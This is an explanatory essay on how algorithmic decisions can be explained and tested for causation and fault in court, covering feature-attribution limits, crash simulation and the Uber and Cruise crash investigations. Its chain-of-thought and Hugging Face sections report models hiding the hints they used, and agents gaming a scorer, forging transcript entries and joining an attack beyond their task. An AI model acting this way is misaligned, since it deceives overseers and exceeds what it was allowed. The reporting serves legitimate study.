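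Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) that some of this unreliability is unavoidable for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. It is linear if a feature's share for a sum of models equals the sum of its shares for each model.

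Suppose a model's only input is income, the applicant's refusal probability is 0.60 and the average is 0.40. Her income's SHAP share is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The share would be the same whether a small pay rise would lower her refusal probability or, through some oddity of the model, increase it. This is because the share depends on how the model treats the whole population, while the effect of a small pay rise depends on how the model behaves close to her own income. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for a rich enough class of models, any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any share. Someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess whether more income would help.

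The theorem applies to models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as large ensembles and deep networks can. It matters less for simple models. In the linear scorecard above, a reader who knows the share and the average can work out whether increasing the factor raises or lowers the score. Even with a flexible model, an expert who has access to it can still answer the applicant's question by entering a slightly higher income and seeing how the result changes.

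*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reached the more pessimistic result that attribution to single factors can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups of factors instead. In the loan example, late payments alone add 0.20, low income alone adds 0.10, and the combination adds another 0.20 on top of those. SHAP splits that last 0.20 equally between the two factors. Reporting it separately would be more informative because the applicant would learn that having both carries an extra penalty in the lender's model.

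*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete when equally accurate models rely on different, closely correlated factors. The Lean proof checker has verified the proof. Suppose income and rent are so closely correlated that one model relies mainly on income and another, equally accurate, relies mainly on rent. Such models belong to what Rudin described as a Rashomon set. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other, a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking has to put one factor above the other. For boosted trees, the paper proves that the ratio between the two factors' credit is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 one factor gets about five times as much credit as the other. The paper adjusts this formula to fit its experiments.

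In a lawsuit, if the lender kept the exact model that refused the applicant, her expert does not need the explanation to stay the same across models, because the court is asking only about that one. The result becomes a serious problem if the lender has retrained the model since, or if the expert has to build a replica from the same data. The replica could be just as accurate and give a different main reason for the refusal.

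Bordt and colleagues (2022) are more pessimistic about litigation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* considers cases in which an explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. The provider wants an accurate model and an explanation that nobody can contest. No uniquely correct explanation exists, so the provider can choose among many defensible ones. The lender in the example could choose how large a neighborhood LIME uses, which population SHAP uses for comparison, and which of the two counterfactuals to put in the letter. It could say only that the applicant's income was too low, and that would be true. People who control a model can also manipulate its explanations.

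This is a good argument against accepting the lender's own explanation as proof. It is much weaker against an applicant's expert who can run the model, because that expert can try the other settings and check the counterfactual that the lender left out. The expert can then treat an attribution as a lead to test. For example, the analysts of the newsgroup model did not have to trust LIME's weights, because they could delete the header words and see how the accuracy changed.

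### Reasons in the model's own words

Language models can produce reasons without any of these methods. Developers train "reasoning" models to write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the final answer. This text may not accurately record how the model reached that answer.

A model's explanation of a single decision is sometimes unreliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the school method of carrying the one, but inside the network the researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit.

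Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more systematic test in 2025, which Young (2026) recounts and extends in *Lie to Me*. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switched to B, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left the hint out were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it exploited them more, but its chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

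Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. A keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that keeps the answers and deletes the working text may be deleting the better evidence. Users of many newer commercial models see only a summary of the working text, so a claimant would have to get the original from the developer.

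These percentages depend on how faithfulness is measured. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young took the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer and applied three classifiers to the same texts. A keyword search classified 74.4% as faithful, the same search backed up by a panel of three language models classified 82.6%, and a single, stricter language model classified 69.7%. One of the models being tested ranked first under the panel method and seventh under the stricter classifier.

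The gap was widest for hints that invited the model to agree with someone. For these hints, the panel accepted 883 texts that the strict judge rejected, while the judge accepted only two that the panel rejected. Young attributes this to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Courts deal with the same difference in human records. If a manager's note mentions an applicant's pregnancy, the court must still decide whether the pregnancy was the reason she was rejected.

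The hints in these tests also pointed to wrong answers, so the results may overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no hints are planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model using different arguments to answer "yes" to two questions that could not both have that answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

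*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* takes a less pessimistic view. It argues that the hidden cue typically nudges a series of small choices in a chain of thought that the model otherwise relies on to reach its answer. On this view, a model can hide a bias but not an elaborate plan, because it needs the written text to carry out the plan. That is reassuring for someone worried about hidden plans, but it doesn't help a job applicant who suspects that a language model marked her down for her name, because her complaint is about a nudge. Rerunning her application under another name would give her better evidence than anything the model wrote.

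Driving models such as Waymo's have also begun to write out reasons, and an investigator would want to read the rationale from just before a crash. The hint studies used exam questions, so their percentages don't apply to driving, but their methods can still be used. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also summarises, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. An investigator could similarly replace "the object on the right is a sign" with "the object on the right is a cyclist" in a driving model's rationale and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the rationale had little influence on the steering. The investigator could also erase the cyclist from the video and see whether the path changes while the rationale stays the same.

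### Reasoning transcripts as evidence of motive

In July 2026, software agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test that OpenAI had set up to be isolated. Three outside investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

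Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and their chains of thought were full of plans to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly meant to reveal how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also found that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Such a long, shared project would be hard to carry out without writing the reasoning down, and the investigators could compare that reasoning with the agents' messages and commands. This makes it much better evidence of motive than a model's account of a single multiple-choice answer.

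The records had flaws that a defence lawyer would raise. Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the false entries it found were small, obvious tests. The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their chains of thought, one of which contains the line "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The three people studying the transcripts had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reports that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

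On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, and its case depends little on explaining the agents' decisions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It cites evidence about the company: years of its own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and an admission that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations, but if it can, it will not need to show why any agent joined in. METR's findings could still help the state, since a company that gives agents impossible tasks might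 be expected to foresee some cheating.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up profits from that conduct. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it would weaken an argument that the problem was unforeseeable if the labs had identified the challenge before July.

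## How can an algorithm be tested for causation and fault?

An investigator who has the software and a record of its inputs can change one fact, run the software again and see what it does. The earlier tests of loan files and chains of thought used the same method. A human driver cannot be rerun this way. A driver who says "I would have stopped if I had seen her" may be mistaken or lying, and a court can only decide whether to believe the claim. To test software after a crash, the investigator usually also has to simulate the road, and needs a definition of "cause" that still works when more than one thing went wrong.

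### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. If two companies carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each company can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway. The loan applicant had the same problem at a threshold of 0.15, where either her late payments or her low income would have been enough for a refusal.

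The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that avoids this. As Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, set it out, a fact is an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. An investigator can set some of the other facts in such a way that changing this fact changes the outcome.
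3. With those other facts set in the same way but this fact unchanged, the outcome still occurs, even if any of the remaining facts return to their actual values.
4. No part of the cause is superfluous.

The late payments can be tested by setting the applicant's income to "not low". Her refusal probability is then 0.30 with late payments and 0.10 without, so at a threshold of 0.15 the late payments determine whether she is refused, and they count as an actual cause. Low income counts by the same reasoning. The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. Someone who blamed her phone number could set both her income and her payments to the good values, change the number, and note that the lender no longer refuses her. But the lender would also accept her with those values and the old number, so the phone number fails the third condition.

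Halpern later modified the definition so that the other facts can only be held at their actual values. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses this version in a system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots. Under this version, the applicant's income has to stay low while the investigator changes her payments, so the two factors are a cause only as a pair. Each factor's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the total number of facts in the cause and facts held fixed, which gives 1/2 here and 1 for a sole but-for cause. These numbers are not shares of the damages and need not add up to 1. Du and Chen prove that, in simple cases where adding a contributing fact never prevents the harm, their method agrees with NESS, a test that tort scholars already use. NESS treats a fact as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of facts that was sufficient for the harm.

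Their system also checks whether each supposed cause took effect. In one test case, two commands to a machine looked identical in the record, but a safety lockout stopped the second before it took effect. In another, both commands got through. Methods that use only the messages had to give the same verdict in both cases, so they were wrong in one.

The same difficulty arises with neural networks that drive. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, removed obstacles from a simulated track and reran a network that steers a car, without looking inside the network. In one scene the car hit obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough by themselves to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 did not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together changed the outcome. An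 expert who stopped after the first finding might have wrongly told a court that obstacle 3 was a but-for cause. The result also depends on how the expert defines the outcome. Yaacov and colleagues checked whether the car still crashed into the same obstacle, so a car that missed obstacle 6 and hit a different one would count as a changed outcome.

### Cross-examining a program

Rerunning an algorithm shows what it would do in one altered situation, but lawyers often want to know about a range of situations, such as whether this car would have pulled out whatever the other driver did. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, a project led from Yale University and Graz University of Technology, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) built a tool called soid that can prove the answers to such questions.

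The investigator first picks the critical moment from the program's logs. Each logged input becomes an equation, such as position = 1.376 or turn signal = "right" for the other car. To pose a counterfactual, the investigator replaces a value or loosens it to a range, such as any position between 1.0 and 1.5, and excludes what really happened.

Next, soid executes the program symbolically, using algebraic symbols instead of numbers for the values that the investigator left open. When the code branches ("if the other car is signalling right, then…"), soid follows every branch that the investigator's conditions allow and records what must be true for the program to reach it. The result is a formula, Π, that covers everything the program could do in those situations.

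The last step uses a solver, software that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If φ describes the situation and β the behaviour in question, such as "the car moves", the three kinds of question become:

| Question | What the solver checks |
|---|---|
| Did the car move? | With every input at its logged value, φ and Π together imply β |
| Might it have moved? | At least one set of values makes φ, Π and β all true |
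| Would it have moved? | No set of values makes φ and Π true and β false |

The solver supplies an example when the answer to a "might" question is yes, and a counterexample when the answer to a "would" question is no. Either can suggest the next question, as a witness's answer does in cross-examination.

Judson and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated crash. A blue self-driving car reaches a junction where a red car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The blue car pulls out, the red car goes straight on, and they collide. The blue car is at fault because it had to give way, but how badly its owner should be treated may depend on why it moved. It could have been driving reasonably and relying on the signal, or driving recklessly, or looking for chances to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. Two questions separate these:

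| Type of car | Could a different turn signal have made it stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

In the second situation, the crash-seeking car waits to bait the other car into driving in front of it. Yet it could explain the real crash by giving the same reason as the reasonable car, that going straight probably would not cause a collision and would bring it closer to its goal. A written rationale from the blue car would therefore be no help, even to someone who trusted it.

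To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the car by trial and error. They rewarded the first for speed but penalised it heavily for crashing, rewarded the second only for speed, and rewarded the third mainly for crashes. The tool had access to the code and logs but not to the rewards or the simulator. When the investigator varied only the turn signal, the first car sometimes stayed put, while the second and third always moved. When the investigator also varied the other car's position, the speed-only car still always moved but the crash-seeking one sometimes waited, so the two tests together distinguished all three versions.

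Confirming what the car did took about 4 seconds on a workstation. The turn-signal questions took about 8 seconds and involved three paths through the program. Adding an irrelevant third car roughly doubled the time, to about 17 seconds, without adding paths. Letting the position vary instead raised the number of paths to 19 and the time to between 139 and 280 seconds. Judson and colleagues think the computing time needed for continuously varying quantities, such as position, could be an obstacle to practical use, since machine learning depends on them.

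Their second example was a program that uses a decision tree to sort patients by health risk. The program expected weight in kilograms and height in metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated a body mass index that was far too low and classified a high-risk patient as low-risk. The tree itself was correct, so an expert who explained only the tree would have missed the error. The tool analyses the whole program as it runs. In about 4 seconds, it found a weight at which the program would have classified the same patient as high-risk, which points the investigator to the weight input and the missing conversion.

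With soid, a person has to think of the right question. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour try to automate the search. Given a failure and a set of recorded runs, their method uses a solver to look for the earliest decision that meets Halpern and Pearl's conditions for a cause. In one example, a neural network has to drive a car out of a valley to a flag at position 0.6. In the failed run, the car accelerated to the right from the start and ended up at 0.11. In another run from the same starting point, it accelerated to the left first and later reached the flag, so the first action in the failed run is a candidate for the cause. They also analysed a lunar lander's controller and an F-16 autopilot simulator. The search gets much harder as the model grows, so they search simplified versions first. This is faster by several orders of magnitude, and any cause it finds is genuine, but it can miss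 some.

These methods are most useful for proving breach. The maker of a real car is unlikely to have rewarded crashes, but it could have released a car that pulls out whatever the other driver signals. Proof of this would suggest that reasonable testing would have found the flaw. Judson and colleagues leave the judgement of fault to people, although some legal scholars would apply the standard for human drivers to the software itself. For causation, soid is only a partial test because it has no model of traffic. It can prove that the blue car would have stayed put, but not what would have happened next.

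### Running the crash again

That takes a simulator. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The analyst builds a baseline from the recorded paths, then reruns the scene with a different decision by the automated vehicle while the other vehicle keeps to its recorded path. In the van case, the expert would first have to reproduce the 37 km/h impact, because a simulation that gets the actual crash wrong can't be trusted to show what would have happened otherwise. Then the expert would insert the label "cyclist" half a second or a second earlier. Investigators of a 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi asked a similar question about earlier braking.

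A crash was preventable if some feasible way of driving would have avoided it. Since it is impossible to test every way of driving, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests one. It replaces the car's own driving with the fuzzy safety model, a reference policy that imitates defensive driving by braking gently and early. It keeps the car on its recorded path and leaves the other vehicle's movements unchanged. If the car now avoids the collision, the collision was preventable. If it still crashes, the result is inconclusive, because swerving or a different braking policy might have worked. A count of preventable crashes made this way is therefore a minimum, and a defendant can't prove that a crash was unavoidable just by showing that one simulated careful driver also crashed.

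Holding the other party's path fixed is a further simplification, because a cyclist who sees a van slow down may slow down too, or speed up to get across.

A simulation also cannot show who was in the wrong. In *CrashAgent* (2025), a language model reads American crash reports and identifies the driver responsible, then a simulator checks whether the crash disappears when that driver behaves differently. *CrashAgent* acknowledges that this check is not enough to establish responsibility, because the simulator contains no traffic laws or rights of way. Most two-car collisions would not have happened if either car had stopped. In Judson and colleagues' crash, the blue car is at fault because of a rule about who gives way, which an expert has to add to the simulation.

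### Comparison with a careful driver

A test can apply a standard of conduct by simulating a good human driver in the same scene. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane, separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a "skilled and attentive human driver", according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that the Japanese delegation proposed one such model. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted broader rules that require fully driverless vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). However, researchers were still working out which collisions such a driver could prevent when *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) appeared.

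Waymo used a model of this kind after one of its driverless cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so that impact would have carried more than five times as much energy. If the model is right, this is good evidence that the car reacted faster than a person would have.

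Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such models start too late. Koopman points out that the comparison measures the reaction once the child is visible and ignores whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. The crash happened at school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

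*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by federal crash investigators at the NTSB, shows why this matters in practice. It places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and the nine-year-old, who reported minor injuries, had got out of a car in a queue of five. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about as much distance as braking from 16 mph to a standstill. By rough arithmetic, then, if the car had been doing 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, and had braked just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. A car that was under the speed limit and reacted faster than a human may therefore still have been going too fast for the conditions. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it released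 the account in March 2026.

A newer model partly addresses Koopman's objection. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, treat driving as an effort to minimise surprise. The simulated driver updates its estimate of what others will do and chooses whether to brake, swerve or both. Waymo (2026), which developed the model with Delft University of Technology, calls it the Reference Driver. The older model mainly estimates when a person would react, whereas this one can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check it, but it is unclear whether the licence would cover an expert paid by a claimant.

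The outcome of a case can depend on the choice of model. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compared how simulated drivers performed in real traffic scenes and in simplified versions of them. The effect of simplifying depended on the type of scene, the driver model and the criteria for passing. An expert should therefore report results for several models and starting points, and the other side should have the files it needs to test others.

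### Can the result be trusted?

The methods that give proofs work on small programs. Judson and colleagues left deep networks to future work, and their cars used a simple learned model inside ordinary code. Methods that only rerun the system, such as Yaacov and colleagues' method, can handle a network of any size, but there are soon too many possible combinations of changes to check, so they have to approximate. For the van's perception network, an expert today could realistically offer many reruns, but not a proof covering every dusk scene.

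The reruns also have to use the software version that was in the vehicle at the time of the crash. An update that changes the weights or a detection threshold can change the result, and the maker may have issued several since then. Judson and colleagues assume that the program and logs match what really ran, but a program's owner can hand over a different one. They mention "defeat devices", software that some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, as a reason to check.

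Even the right version may not give the same output twice. Some programs deliberately use random numbers, and soid cannot yet handle such programs. Du and Chen found that a language model's output can also vary because a server processing several requests together may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors. To replay a run exactly, they fix the weights and the random seed and run one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. If a company hosts a model without releasing it, an auditor can only repeat the run many times and report how often the harm occurs.

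That may be enough in a civil case. If the van hits the cyclist in 90 of 100 reruns with the original software and in 20 of 100 with a corrected network, at most 20 of the 90 crashes would have happened anyway. The correction would therefore have prevented at least 70 of the 90, or 78%. If the simulation is sound, the cyclist has shown that the error was more likely than not a but-for cause.

Logs need protection because everyone who controls them may have something to lose. In Du and Chen's design, each agent signs its messages cryptographically, and the system seals them in batches so that later changes are detectable. A forged message fails the check, and a deleted one leaves a gap that the audit reports as uncertainty. These measures do not help if a camera recorded the scene badly, or if the agents influenced one another outside the recorded channel. The new UN rules require vehicles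 to store safety-relevant data, and require virtual test tools, such as simulators, to meet credibility criteria.

An accurate log can still mislead an investigator who looks only for causes. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs an agent to issue a harmful command whenever a message from an innocent colleague is present. That message is then a but-for cause of the harm, and an exact replay confirms it. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if its conduct both caused the harm and broke a duty registered in advance. On more than 1,000 simulated incidents, with structures drawn from real robot accidents, the system identified the causes without error. However, Du and Chen built both the system and the benchmark, and calculated the right answers by the same kind of replay. The comparison with language models is more telling, because the models blamed someone every time an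 accident was nobody's fault, even though they could answer "none".

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. The van's case would also depend on the standard. At 36 km/h the van could have stopped in about 12 metres, and the cyclist was 13 metres away when the label changed. If a careful driver would have slowed to that speed at dusk, the collision was preventable even with the late label. The maker's expert would start the simulation when the cyclist began to cross, with the van already travelling at 50 km/h.

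## What have investigators been able to explain about self-driving car crashes?

The public record describes two self-driving crashes down to fractions of a second. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking across the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman and dragged her about 20 feet. Both cars had modular driving systems that logged the labels they assigned and the paths they predicted, and both companies gave investigators the logs. The investigators identified the stages that failed and the design choices that made the outcome worse. They did not publish an explanation of why the networks produced the outputs they did, so the two crashes are a good test of how much the lack of such an explanation matters.

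### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

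| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
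| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. The problems began when the software labelled her and got worse when it predicted her path. After labelling an object, the software assigned it a goal, then predicted its path from that goal and its past positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was typically to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

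Whenever the software changed its label for the woman crossing the road, it discarded her past positions and so had no record of her movement. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue up the next lane. If it had consistently labelled her "pedestrian", it could have used her movement to predict that she would cross, but it never gave her that label.

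The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the software braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

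The one-second delay probably did less harm than the limit on how fast braking could build up, which meant the brakes needed more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. By rough arithmetic, a car that began braking at 1.2 seconds within Uber's limits would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. Engineers chose these numbers, and a court can work out their effect without knowing anything about the network.

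Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of operators' behavior.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may overstate how well the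 braking would have worked.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a further test in which Uber reran the crash data on its software from September 2018. This version kept an object's past positions when its label changed and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that it labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That is good evidence that a feasible design would have saved her. But the new version also included other changes and labelled her correctly, so the test can't show whether keeping the past positions would have been enough by itself.

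The investigation did not explain why the perception software classified the pedestrian as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" but never as "pedestrian". The NTSB's own account is not quite consistent. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk, but in its later analysis it connects the crosswalk only to the prediction of her path and simply calls object identification a challenging task for any automated system.

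The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but its conclusions cover much of what a claimant would have to prove. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and that Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs were also factors. It treated the wrong labels as a risk that Uber should have planned for. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training prepared them for it. These facts, which all come from company records and interviews, are evidence of breach and foreseeability.

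A claimant could also have proved causation without explaining the labels. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact, and Volvo's simulation suggests that its braking system would have done the same. Each failure can be a but-for cause, as late payments and low income both were for the refused loan applicant. The claimant would have needed to explain the labels only if the case rested on the claim that Uber should have trained a better classifier.

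However, a federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages, so a claimant's lawyers would have had to prove the same facts from the underlying data and from witnesses.

### San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan driven by a human. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and drove away.

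Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two into a single timeline, from which these entries come:

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
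|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating | |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of the car | 18.4 |
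| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, so why the network made it matters less than whether a car should speed up towards a pedestrian based on a prediction.

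Koopman thinks this may have broken Californian law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take all due care and reduce speed "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety. The defence could argue that this wording does not always require drivers to slow down. It would also be hard to show that the harm was foreseeable. A slower car would have been further back when she landed, but drivers slow down to avoid hitting pedestrians as they cross, not because another car might throw them into their path.

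The next missed opportunity is easier to trace to a design decision. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that suggested a collision. But the planning stage checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. Nobody had designed it to respond to a likely collision between two other road users. When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was more than 20 metres from where it would hit her, and it needed roughly six metres to stop.

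According to Exponent, the car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. The software ordered braking half a second after that. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Its claim that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then need another second or so to brake. Whether that excuses the first impact depends on whether a court compares the car with a human driver or with what a computer could have done.

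No such comparison helps Cruise with the dragging of the woman. The software used the object's last tracked position to determine where on the car the collision had occurred. In the final moment, the lidar sensors used for this detected little except the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after halting. It stopped again only because the woman's body was interfering with a wheel, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fallback.

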